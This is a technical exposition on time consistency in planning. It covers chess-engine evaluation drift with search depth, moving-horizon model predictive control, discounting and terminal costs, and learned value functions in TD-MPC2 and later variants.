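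The other interpretation starts from the fact that the board has not changed. The position and the rules already determine which move is best, and searching adds no observations. How long the search runs may depend on the computer's speed or the time left on the clock, neither of which affects how good the moves are. If the engine would pay a small fee to replace its planned move with one it ranks higher, someone who controls its budget could charge it to switch from A to B and then again to switch back.

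Paying to switch and then to switch back isn't necessarily irrational. An investor who sells a share after bad news and buys it back after good news pays two commissions, but we wouldn't call that irrational if the news was unpredictable. Even frequent reversals can be reasonable. We can calculate from Guid's figures for balanced positions that when Crafty changed its best move at depth 11, it changed straight back at depth 12 about 31% of the time. A well-calibrated engine might do the same if the two moves had almost equal values.

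If a trader could predict the reversals from information the investor already had, the trader could profit reliably, and the investor should have acted on the prediction. This suggests that testing whether reversals are predictable from such information would distinguish the two interpretations better than counting reversals does.

### The predictable-drift test

If V_N is a well-formed estimate of some fixed quantity, such as the probability of winning, then for any larger budget M

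$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_M - V_N \mid \text{information at budget } N\right] = 0$$

Deterministic searches involve no chance, so the average here is over many positions that look alike at budget N. Individual evaluations may rise or fall, but the system should not be able to predict the direction. If positions with an estimated 60% chance of winning average 70% after a longer search, the first estimate should have been 70%.

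Chess engines seem to fail this test. Crafty's average evaluation of positions that it rated at 2 pawns or better for White at depth 12 rose from 2.64 at depth 3 to 3.68 at depth 12, and Rybka's rose from 2.49 to 3.75. In balanced positions, neither average changed by more than 0.03. In *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* (2017), Guid and Bratko also report that evaluations of won positions tend to rise with depth and those of lost positions tend to fall.

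But Guid sorted the positions by their deepest evaluations, which can make scores appear to drift even when they don't on average. Suppose that every position scores 1.5 at first, and a deeper search moves half of them to 1 and half to 2. The average is still 1.5, but if we look only at the positions that ended at 2, all of them rose. A proper test would sort positions by their shallow evaluations and then see where they ended up.

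The rook endgame results don't have this flaw, because Sadikov and colleagues included every position regardless of its evaluation and knew all the true values. The bias that appeared when lookahead began was therefore real and predictable. We also have good reason to expect some real drift in won chess positions, because evaluators usually give higher scores to positions closer to victory, and ordinary minimax passes the score at the end of the search back to the start without reducing it. A deeper search that makes progress will therefore return a higher score.

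Guid argues that this is how evaluations should behave, since a program that gives every won position the same score can't use those scores to make progress toward a win. One version of Rybka gave every won position in the rook endgame a score of 4.92 when it searched four or more plies. In 100 games from positions 16 moves from checkmate, it several times failed to mate within the 50 moves the rules allow, even with a 12-ply search. With a two-ply search, where the scores still varied, it won every game.

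That is a good argument against constant scores, but it doesn't show that evaluations have to drift. If the planner multiplies values by a discount factor for each ply, faster wins are worth more, yet the correct value of a position is the same at every search depth. Crafty's scores in won positions rise by about 4% a ply, so a discount factor of about 0.96 would roughly cancel the rise (ignoring the selection problem). The drift occurs because the evaluator rewards progress but the backup rule doesn't discount.

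Drift in the evaluations also doesn't change the choice of move if the scores of all moves rise by the same amount. Guid found that in won positions the evaluations of better moves rise faster, which widens the gaps and makes reversals less likely. To test preferences, we should therefore apply the formula to the difference between two moves' values. If we could predict an average change in that difference from the shallow search, that would be evidence against the benign interpretation.

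If we treat visit shares as AlphaZero's preferences, one source of drift in its search clearly fails this version of the test. The penalty for departing from the prior depends on N, so when the prior and the values disagree, anyone who knows both can predict the reversal.

The result also depends on whose information we use. Someone who recognized a ring in one of KataGo's games could predict that its 99% estimate would collapse, but the collapse could not be predicted from KataGo's evaluations. Its estimate could be well formed given what its network represents and still be exploitable by an opponent who knows more.

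### Budgets that vary within one game

Reversals have practical consequences when the budget changes between moves. Chess programs have limited time for the whole game and often spend more of it on difficult positions. Suppose a program searches five plies and finds a line that sacrifices a knight, makes a quiet move, and then wins the queen, for a net gain of 6 points. It plays the sacrifice. On the next move it has little time left and searches only one ply, so it ignores the quiet move and takes a pawn, leaving it with a net loss of 2 points. A program that always searched one ply would not have sacrificed the knight, and one that always searched five would have won the queen. Keeping the earlier search results would prevent this particular mistake, as long as the opponent plays a reply that the search covered.

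Human players also search less deeply when short of time. In *Depth of Satisficing*, Biswas and Regan used the depth at which an engine exposed players' mistakes to estimate how deeply the players had searched. Their estimates were lower for moves 26 to 40, when many players are short of time, than for moves 9 to 25.

The budget can also vary between moves in the same position. Guid gives an example from the 1954 world championship match between Mikhail Botvinnik and Vasily Smyslov, in which White had two tempting moves, a pawn move and a knight move. Crafty preferred the better pawn move at every depth from 7 to 17. At depth 9, the pawn move scored 2.62 and the knight move 2.01, but the knight move scored 2.84 at depth 12. An engine that searched the pawn move to depth 9 and the knight move to depth 12 would therefore have chosen the worse move.

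Engines often search moves to unequal depths, and Monte Carlo tree search does so by design. If evaluations rise with depth, a move can look better partly because it was searched more deeply, and then receive still more search. Guid proposes accounting for depth when comparing scores. For a program like AlphaZero, one would first need to measure whether its estimated chances of winning also rise with depth, because they are on a different scale from the pawn-based scores of Crafty and Rybka.

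## When replanning over a moving horizon keeps to its own plan

A chess program whose search budget changes between moves can start a sacrifice and then fail to follow it up. A model predictive controller always plans the same number of steps ahead, but its planning window moves forward each time it acts. This shift can change its plan even when everything has gone as predicted.

### The control loop

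The designer supplies a window of H steps, a reward or cost for each step, and a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At every step, the controller measures the current state, finds the sequence of H actions with the best predicted total reward or cost, and carries out only the first action.

As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, engineers would ideally find a policy that minimizes cost over an unlimited future. That problem is usually intractable, so the controller keeps solving a short one instead. In terms of rewards, it maximizes

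$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^i R(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^H V(s_H)\right]$$

where V is the terminal value. This can be zero, a formula that an engineer worked out, or a network's estimate, as in TD-MPC2.

Murphy calls this "open loop" planning because the controller chooses all H actions without knowing which states it will be in when it carries out the later ones.

### New information and changes of mind

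Most changes of plan are harmless. If a robot plans to pass a chair on the left and someone moves the chair, the robot should go another way. Time inconsistency is a problem because the agent departs from its plan even though everything else goes as predicted. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) attributes this to bad planning, since the agent has wrongly predicted its own behaviour.

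Open-loop planning produces many changes of plan that don't fit this description. Suppose a robot must leave through one of two doors, only one of which is unlocked, and will see which one after its first step. In an open-loop plan, the door is fixed in advance, so the plan has a 50% chance of success. But the robot looks, replans and always gets out. Any change of door comes from new information, but open-loop planning can still cause a bad decision. If a third exit worked 60% of the time, the controller would choose it over the two doors, because its 50% estimate for the doors ignores the chance to replan.

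### Discounting and time consistency

Even with perfect predictions, a moving window can change how much the controller cares about each future reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe this with a separate set of discount weights for each time step. Let w_k(t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Four common choices are:

| Discounting | Weight w_k(t) for t ≥ k | Time-consistent? |
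|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | No |
| Fixed end date m | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Geometric | γ^(t−k) | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |

A plain moving window with no terminal value is the constant horizon. Economists often use the hyperbolic form to explain why people reverse their choice between $100 and $110 a day later. With κ = 0.2 per day, day 31 has 97% of day 30's weight when both are a month away, so $110 on day 31 is worth more than $100 on day 30. When day 30 arrives, day 31 has only 83% of day 30's weight, so the $100 is worth more.

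Lattimore and Hutter prove that discounting is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each step k, there is a number α_k such that

$$w_k(t) = \alpha_k\, w_1(t) \quad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

The weights on the remaining steps may all grow or shrink by the same factor, but their ratios must stay fixed. Fixed ratios are sufficient because multiplying every reward by the same factor doesn't change which plan is best. To see that they are also necessary, consider an agent choosing between one reward at time t₁ and another at time t₂. We can pick the sizes of the two rewards so that the agent is indifferent at step 1. If the ratio of the weights has changed by step k, the agent is no longer indifferent, and a slight adjustment to one reward makes the agent strictly prefer one option at step 1 and the other at step k.

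The factor α_k is γ^(1−k) for geometric discounting and 1 for a fixed end date. A constant horizon of two steps fails because an agent gives step 3 a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2, and no factor can scale 0 to 1.

If the weights depend only on the delay, t − k, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice. Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. But consistency doesn't guarantee that an agent looks far enough ahead. Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that geometric discounting has an effective horizon too. With γ = 0.95, half of the weight falls on roughly the next 14 steps, and for any γ there is some task that requires looking further.

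Hutter attaches the weights to dates instead of delays. If a reward at step t always has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), the ratios between weights never change, so the agent is consistent. At step k, half of the remaining weight falls on the next k steps, so the agent becomes more farsighted as it ages.

### An agent that always postpones

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly a constant horizon can fail. At every step, an agent can either wait or collect a reward, after which there are no more. The reward starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on as the agent waits.

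Suppose the agent has a window of two steps and no discounting. It can collect 1/2 now or plan to collect 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 one step later, and waits again. It always plans to collect at the next step but never does, so it earns nothing. It learns nothing new along the way, because it knew all the rewards from the start.

A longer window doesn't help. With a window of 100 steps, the best plan is to collect on the last step, which is still 99 steps away each time the agent replans.

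A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 behaves differently. The table shows the discounted value of each stopping time, calculated at the start and again after each wait.

| Collect after | Value at the start | After one wait | After two waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 waits | 0.500 | – | – |
| 1 wait | 0.600 | 0.667 | – |
| 2 waits | 0.6075 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| 3 waits | 0.583 | 0.648 | 0.720 |

Moving one column to the right divides each remaining value by 0.9, which leaves their order unchanged, so the agent collects after two waits, as planned. In this example, the discounting matters more than the window's length, since an agent with γ = 0.9 and a window of only two steps would also stop after two waits.

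Consistency alone doesn't prevent the failure. An agent with no discounting and an unlimited horizon can get a reward as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough, so every state before collection has value 1. Collecting always gives a reward below 1, so waiting always looks better. These values satisfy the Bellman equation and the agent never changes its plan, but it still receives no reward. Hutter discusses a similar example and describes the problem as "Immortal agents are lazy".

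Chess programs also search over a moving window, and their horizon effect is closely related to this failure, except that the program postpones a loss instead of a gain. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing agents, presumably because most strategic games don't reward endless postponement.

An agent that knows about its inconsistency could plan around it. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, with its own discount weights. In the two-step example, the current player should wait if the next one will collect, and collect if the next one will wait. This gives two stable arrangements, one where the players at odd steps are willing to collect and one where the players at even steps are. The first player does better under the second arrangement, because it waits once and receives 2/3. Often there is no such obvious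 way to choose, which Lattimore and Hutter see as another reason to use consistent discounting.

Cohen and Elliott (2018) raise a different objection in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*. An agent that predicts what it will do tomorrow has to consider everything up to the end of tomorrow's window. Tomorrow's agent must do the same for the day after, so the window extends indefinitely, and the agent might as well have used a long window from the start.

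### Small inconsistencies

Real discount weights are never perfectly consistent, if only because computers round numbers. Lattimore and Hutter show that small departures do little damage. They measure the agent's regret, which is how much it loses by replanning at every step instead of following its original plan, judged by its weights at step 1. To compare the weights at two steps, they add up the differences over all the later times that both cover:

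$$D(j,k)=\sum_{i\ge \max(j,k)} \left|w_j(i)-w_k(i)\right|$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the original plan has nothing left to gain from step t onwards, then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; D(1,t)+\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}D(k,k+1)$$

The regret can come very close to this bound in an environment designed for the purpose, so no general argument could improve it much.

We can use the bound to check whether lengthening the window is a good remedy. Suppose a controller discounts geometrically and ignores everything after H steps. If we express all weights relative to step 1, two consecutive windows differ only in the new step at the far end, which has a weight of at most γᴴ. Adding up these differences gives a bound of at most 2γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a window of 50 steps, the regret cannot exceed about 0.10, out of a possible total reward of 9.95. With a window of 10 steps, the bound is 4.5 out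 of 6.5, which guarantees very little.

Without discounting, the new step at the end of each window has full weight. The bound becomes 2H, twice the maximum the agent could earn in the window, so it is uninformative at any window length. This agrees with the postponement example, where an agent that doesn't discount fails at every window length.

### Terminal values and longer windows

The most direct remedy is an exact terminal value. If the score at the end of the window equals the best total obtainable from there on, the controller is solving the problem with no horizon limit. By the principle of optimality, the rest of its plan is then still optimal after the first action, so replanning can only change which of several tied plans it follows. This is the zero-residual case of the earlier result on Bellman consistency.

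A simple control problem shows what happens when the terminal value is wrong. Suppose a machine part is at distance x from its target, and a controller can move it by any amount u at each step. Each step adds a penalty of x² for error and u² for effort. The controller has a perfect model and minimizes the total penalty without discounting.

If the cost from the next step onwards is p times the squared distance, the best move removes a fraction p/(1 + p) of the distance. The total cost is then 1 + p/(1 + p) times x². The exact value of p must come out of this calculation unchanged:

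$$p = 1+\frac{p}{1+p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2}\approx 1.618$$

With a terminal cost of 1.618x², the controller removes 61.8% of the remaining distance at every step and plans to do the same at the next one, whatever the length of its window. The table shows the results with no terminal cost and with one of 10x², which is much too high. "Now" is the fraction of the distance that the controller removes immediately, and "next" is the fraction of the rest that it plans to remove one step later.

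| Window | No terminal cost: now | Next | Terminal cost 10x²: now | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0% | – | 90.9% | – |
| 2 steps | 50.0% | 0% | 65.6% | 90.9% |
| 3 steps | 60.0% | 50.0% | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| 4 steps | 61.5% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 62.4% |

At the next step, the controller uses its "now" percentage again instead of the one it planned. With a two-step window and no terminal cost, it plans to halve the distance and then stop, but at the next step it halves the distance again. With the high terminal cost, it plans to remove 90.9% of the remaining distance at the next step but removes only 65.6%.

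Both columns approach 61.8% as the window grows, and each extra step cuts the controller's distance from that value by a factor of about seven. *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control* (2018) proves a similar result for a broader class of problems. Its error estimates contain a term that shrinks exponentially with window length, and faster when the terminal cost is more accurate.

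Longer windows and better terminal costs are partly interchangeable. *On receding-horizon approximation in time-varying optimal control* (2023) uses dynamic programming to show that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, a controller with a multi-step window behaves exactly like a one-step controller with a suitable terminal cost. In the example, one backup turns a terminal cost of 10x² into 1.909x², so planning two steps with the first is equivalent to planning one step with the second. Extra planning steps improve the terminal cost in the same way that lookahead improves an evaluator.

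The planner can also keep the end date fixed, so that the window shrinks as time passes. This case is in the discounting table, and it is perfectly consistent. It suits a task with a deadline, such as docking a spacecraft by noon, but not a heating system that has to run indefinitely.

### Terminal constraints

A high terminal cost discourages a plan from ending in a bad state but doesn't forbid it. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) makes this point about safety. If a robot's planning window ends just before the robot would hit a wall, the optimizer may still select that plan because faster progress on the way outweighs the penalty for ending there.

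A terminal constraint rules out such plans by requiring the last state to lie in a chosen set. For the robot, this could be the set of states from which it can still brake in time. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), engineers choose the set so that reaching it guarantees the properties they need after the window ends, such as safety or stability. Ideally, the set would contain every state from which the robot can stay safe forever.

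A suitable set also ensures that the controller doesn't run out of acceptable plans. If every state in the set has an action that keeps the system in the set, the controller can reuse the rest of its old plan after each step and add one such action at the end. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility. It depends on an accurate model, because an unexpected push can leave the system in a state from which no acceptable plan exists.

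A terminal constraint restricts where each plan ends but doesn't force the controller to follow the plan. In the postponement example, requiring every plan to end with the reward collected wouldn't stop the agent with a two-step window from postponing forever, because its plans already end that way.

### Why a controller can be stable without being consistent

Control engineers usually care less about whether a controller follows its plans than about whether it is stable, meaning that it brings the system to its target and keeps it there. *Constrained model predictive control*, a review by Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), is a standard reference on when a controller is stable. The usual proof uses the old plan, shifted by one step, to show that the cost must fall.

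Let ℓ(x, u) be the cost of taking action u in state x, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Let F be the terminal cost, and let J(x) be the lowest cost of any plan from x that ends in the terminal set. The proof needs one assumption. From every state x in the terminal set, some action u must lead to a state x′ that is also in the set and satisfies

$$\ell(x,u)+F(x') \le F(x)$$

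Suppose the best plan from x₀ uses actions u₀ to u_{H−1} and passes through states x₁ to x_H. The controller carries out u₀ and arrives at x₁. One plan available there is to follow the remaining H − 1 actions and then take the action that the assumption provides. Compared with the original plan, this one:

- no longer includes the cost of the first step, ℓ(x₀, u₀)
- no longer includes the old terminal cost, F(x_H)
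- adds the cost of the new last step and the new terminal cost, which together are at most F(x_H).

The shifted plan therefore costs at most J(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, u₀). The controller looks for the cheapest plan from x₁, so it will find one at least as good:

$$J(x_1)\le J(x_0)-\ell(x_0,u_0)$$

The planned cost falls at every step by at least ℓ, the cost of that step. It can't fall below zero, so the step costs must shrink towards zero. Under mild technical conditions, the system then approaches its target.

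The assumption resembles the Bellman equation for costs, but with "at most" in place of "equals". The terminal cost may be far too high as long as one step of lookahead never raises it. Time consistency in every situation would generally require equality, which the proof doesn't use. The old plan is only a fallback that limits the new plan's cost, and the controller can choose a completely different one.

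The machine part with a two-step window and a terminal cost of 10x² shows both properties. One step of lookahead lowers the coefficient from 10 to 1.909, so the assumption holds. Starting from x = 1, the planned cost is 1.656 and the first step accounts for 1.431 of it, so the next plan's cost can be at most 0.226. It is 0.196. The part moves steadily to its target, even though the controller discards the second action of every plan. The total cost is 1.622, compared with 1.618 for the optimal policy, so the inconsistency raises the cost by about 0.3%.

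With no terminal cost, the assumption fails because one step of lookahead raises the factor from 0 to 1. The one-step controller then never moves the part. Controllers with longer windows still reach the target, so the assumption is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

The proof also doesn't need perfect optimization, which matters because many real problems have several locally best plans and an optimizer may find a different one each time it runs. A controller can start from the shifted plan and accept only changes that reduce the plan's cost. It then keeps the guarantee even if its optimizer finds no improvement, and it doesn't switch between equally good plans.

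This proof requires a positive cost at every step away from the target, so it doesn't cover the agent that postpones forever, for which waiting has zero cost. If each wait had a cost of 0.1, the agent with a two-step window would wait once, since the reward would rise by 0.167. It would then collect 2/3, because the next increase is only 0.083.

### Controllers that avoid risk

The controllers so far minimize expected cost. If a robot might injure someone, an engineer may want to weight bad outcomes more heavily, but many ways of doing so introduce a new inconsistency even if the window never moves.

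*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2014) gives an example with two random moves, each up or down. The cost is 100 if the two moves differ and 0 if they match. The probability of "up" is unknown but is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the controller measures risk as the higher of the two expected costs.

Before the first move, both probabilities give a 48% chance that the two moves differ, so the risk is 48. After the first move, whether it was up or down, the worst case is a 60% chance that the second move differs, so the risk rises to 60. If the controller can choose a certain cost of 50 instead, it prefers the gamble before the first move and the certain cost after it.

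The reversal happens because the worst case changes. At the start, the calculation uses a single probability for both moves. After an upward move, the worst probability of "up" is 0.4, and after a downward move it is 0.6.

Chow and Pavone solve this by applying the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. The risk after the first move is 60 in both cases, so the risk at the start is also 60, and the controller prefers the certain cost of 50 throughout. They cite a theorem showing that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form. The form resembles a Bellman backup with a worst-case average instead of an ordinary one.

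The drawback of the nested measure is that it is more cautious. No single probability in the original set gives an expected cost of 60 at the start. The nested measure in effect allows the probability to change to the worse value after the first move, which may be too pessimistic if the engineer believes the probability is fixed.

Chow and Pavone build a controller that minimizes a nested risk measure over a moving window. It applies to linear systems whose behaviour varies randomly between a finite number of known cases. An engineer can choose a risk measure anywhere between expected cost and the worst case. Chow and Pavone prove that the controller is stable and express its calculations as a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve reliably.

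"Time-consistent" in their title describes how the controller measures risk, not whether it will follow its plans as the window moves. Cohen and Elliott examine this difference for investors. An investor with a one-year window judges a portfolio today by its risk at month 12, and next month by its risk at month 13. Even if the risk measure is time-consistent, the best portfolio for month 12 may not be the best one for month 13. Banking rules use such windows too. Under the Basel II accords, which Cohen and Elliott mention, regulators assess market risk over ten days and credit risk over one year.

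They show that decisions made with a moving window are not time-consistent in general, and propose a weaker standard called dependability. A plan is dependable if the actions the agent eventually takes, even when they depart from the plan, are at least as good as the plan by the measure the agent used to make it. The robot with two doors meets this standard, since it planned for a 50% chance of getting out and always gets out.

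Dependability allows improvement only if the agent originally considered a limited set of plans. If it had already found the best of all possible plans, no later change could look better by the same measure. Cohen and Elliott prove that a simple investment problem with a moving window is dependable under certain assumptions about the available policies. The postponing agent is not dependable, because it expects 2/3 from its plan at the start and ends up with nothing.

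## Learned values and models inside a predictive controller

An engineer can check by hand that a terminal cost of 10x² meets the stability condition for the machine part, but nobody can do this for a neural network that scores a humanoid robot's states. If the model is also a network, the robot may not end up where the model predicted. Controllers with learned parts therefore have few guarantees, and the length of the planning window influences which network's errors hurt performance more.

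### How long the window should be

In a window of H steps, the planner uses the model H times in a row and then the value network once. A longer window pushes the value network's errors further into the future, where they matter less. But each prediction starts from the one before it, so the model's errors build up.

The machine part example shows both effects. Suppose the model predicts that each action moves the part half as far as it really does. The table shows how much the controller's actual total cost exceeds the optimum of 1.618x².

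| Window | Exact terminal cost | Terminal cost 10x² | No terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.3% | 130% | Never moves |
| 2 steps | 1.2% | 21% | 12% |
| 3 steps | 3.0% | 9.0% | Under 0.01% |
| 4 steps | 3.9% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Very long | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

With an exact terminal cost, extra planning steps only add model error, so the shortest window is best. With a terminal cost of 10x², every extra step helps. With no terminal cost, three steps are best because two errors cancel. Ignoring costs beyond the window makes the control inputs too small, while a model that underestimates their effect makes them too large.

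Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023), in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*, bound the combined effect for linear systems with quadratic costs. Let ε be the error in the terminal cost, and let m be a quantity that grows with the model's error. In the simplest case, the error left after planning is at most a constant times

$$q^{H-1}\,\varepsilon + m\,\frac{1-q^{H-1}}{1-q}$$

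where q is less than 1. The expression starts at ε for a one-step window and moves steadily towards m/(1 − q) as the window grows. The best window is therefore a single step if ε is the smaller of the two, and as long as possible if it is the larger.

Shi and colleagues also simulated 25 controllers for random systems with ten state variables. Most did best with either one step or the longest window, as the bound suggests. A few did best with an intermediate window, such as two or three steps, but the advantage over a long window was small. Performance levelled off once the window was longer than about five steps, so the window need not be very long.

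With no terminal cost, the bound always improves with a longer window, whereas the machine part did best with three steps. These results are compatible because a worst-case bound must hold even when errors don't cancel.

For systems that aren't linear, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, use a bound from earlier work. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and values can be as large as R/(1 − γ), it simplifies to

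$$\frac{2\gamma R\,m}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\eta + 2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

Here m is the model's largest error in its transition probabilities, η is how far the optimizer falls short of the best plan, and ε is again the value error. The window length does not appear in the model's term because even a one-step planner has to predict where its action leads, and it does so again at every step. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and m = 0.01, the first term alone is 198, although no policy can achieve a return above 100.

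In practice, researchers choose the window by experiment and by how much computation is available. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), which introduced the predecessor of TD-MPC2, lengthens the window gradually early in training because the model is inaccurate at first. *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control* (Morita, Yamamori and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned terminal value to shorten the window enough for a simulated two-legged balancing robot to plan in real time.

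A learned terminal value is specific to the task it was trained on. If an engineer changed the cost function but kept the old network, the controller would optimize the new cost inside the window while still using the old task's value estimate for everything beyond it. Morita and colleagues avoid this by giving the network the current goal as an input.

### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

TD-MPC2 plans over latent states, the compressed internal states its encoder produces. The optimizer draws many action sequences at random, some of them from the policy network. For each sequence, the learned model predicts the latent states and rewards that would follow, and the value network scores the final state. The optimizer shifts its sampling towards the sequences with the highest total of predicted rewards and final score, and repeats this a fixed number of times. *Inference Time Policy Optimization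 for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) estimates that this requires predicting about 9,200 latent states per action.

The robot carries out the first action, and the next search starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step. The stability proof for ordinary predictive control uses the same shifted plan, but here the plan is only a starting point for the search. Nothing ensures that the value network meets the condition the proof requires, or that a plan with a better predicted score is really better.

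The model is trained to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value. It doesn't have to predict the robot's sensor readings, so it can ignore details that don't affect the reward. *TD-MPC2* reports strong results on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and reliability in deployment as open problems.

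### A value network for the wrong policy

The value network learns by moving its score for an action towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q(z', p(z'))$$

where r is the reward received, z′ is the next latent state, Q is the value network's score for an action in a state, and p(z′) is the action that the policy network would take there. But the robot doesn't act on the policy network's choices. It acts on the planner's. Using the planner's choice in every training target would require a full search each time, so TD-MPC2 uses the policy network to save computation.

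*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) finds that TD-MPC2's policy network performs poorly on its own in difficult tasks, such as making a simulated dog or humanoid run, while the planner does much better.

Even a perfect estimate of the policy network's value would therefore be the wrong terminal value. It would give the expected return if the policy network took over at the end of the window, but the planner stays in control. If the planner acts better than the policy network, the estimate is too low. The estimate also has a non-zero Bellman residual wherever the policy network's action isn't the best one, so the planner's choices can depend on the window even if the value network matches its training target exactly.

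In practice, the estimates are too high. Lin and colleagues compared them with the average return from 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone:

| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The policy network's return is the right standard for the network's training, but the planner's return is usually higher, so these figures overstate the error in predicting the planner's return.

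Lin and colleagues trace the overestimation to missing data. In AlphaZero's self-play, the program tends to play into positions it overrates, loses, and corrects the score. In TD-MPC2, the policy network may favour an overrated action that the planner rejects after looking ahead. The robot then never tries the action, so the value network keeps learning from its own inflated score.

They illustrate this with a small graph that has two final states, one of them overrated. When the planner starts on the left, its search finds the better final state and it always goes there, so it never detects the error. When it starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse state. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have visited the overrated state and corrected that state's estimate.

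Lin and colleagues also argue that the gap between planner and policy network grows over training. Their evidence is weaker here because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap. With γ = 0.99 and a three-step window, the limit allows the gap to become 66 times larger in each round, which shows that growth is possible but not that it happens.

### Bringing the policy closer to the planner

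The remedy in TD-M(PC)² is to train the policy network to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + \beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\,\right]$$

where π is the policy network's distribution over actions and μ is the distribution the planner used when it collected the data. The first term favours actions with high value, the second keeps some randomness, and the third is new. It penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take, so the value network mostly has to score actions for which it has data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code.

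Lin and colleagues report much less overestimation on all four tasks. Average return more than doubled on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, but rose only slightly on seven easier tasks. On two tasks, a policy network that imitated the planner without using the value estimates did almost as well. This suggests most of the benefit comes from staying close to the data.

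The match is still imperfect because the stored data come from many past versions of the planner. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* instead trains the policy network to imitate the planner directly. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) makes the policy's pull towards the planner adjustable, and warns that the mismatch is especially harmful when the window is short. With γ = 0.99 and a three-step window, for example, the terminal value keeps 97% of its weight.

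Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, argue that matching the two policies is not enough. Their system, PL-MPC, adds three changes to TD-M(PC)²:

- value targets include several steps of reward, mostly observed ones, before relying on the value network
- the planner lowers a terminal value when several value networks disagree about it
- the policy network imitates the planner more strongly in episodes that went well.

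The table shows average returns on five HumanoidBench tasks. TD-MPC2 trained for two million steps and the others for three million, which favours the newer systems somewhat.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 | 852 | 658 |
| Slide | 210 | 902 | 910 |
| Sit, hard version | 744 | 821 | 635 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 199 | 466 |
| Balance, hard version | 102 | 98 | 387 |

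PL-MPC beat TD-M(PC)² on eight of the thirteen tasks tested and did worse on five. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 255 on the hard balancing task. Without the penalty for disagreement, the average fell from 387 to 206 on that task and from 466 to 296 on the hurdles, so the penalty seems to help there. But networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, and Boyalakuntla and colleagues describe disagreement as only a rough stand-in for error.

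They also tested both systems on a real robot arm that had to place a wrench over a nut. With the nut size used in training, PL-MPC succeeded in 74% of 31 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Planning towards a picture

TD-MPC2 needs rewards to learn its values. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents a controller, V-JEPA 2-AC, that plans without rewards. It uses an encoder trained on large amounts of video and a network that predicts how the encoder's output changes when a robot arm moves. The second network learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, with no labels for tasks or success.

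A person specifies the task with a picture of the desired result. The planner searches for the actions that minimize the distance between the encodings of the predicted outcome and the picture. It carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again. The distance is measured only at the end of the planning window, so it takes the place of a terminal value.

The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data and ran each task ten times in each one. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations.

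| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Replanning can make up for fairly large model errors. In one reaching task, the best-scoring action moves the arm only about half as far as it should, but repeated half-steps still bring it to its goal.

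Longer tasks, such as picking up and placing an object, need more help. For this task, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures and had the planner pursue the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final picture for 4. The distance between pictures gives little information about which steps have to come first, so a person supplied that knowledge. A value network could in principle learn that grasping the object brings the robot closer to success.

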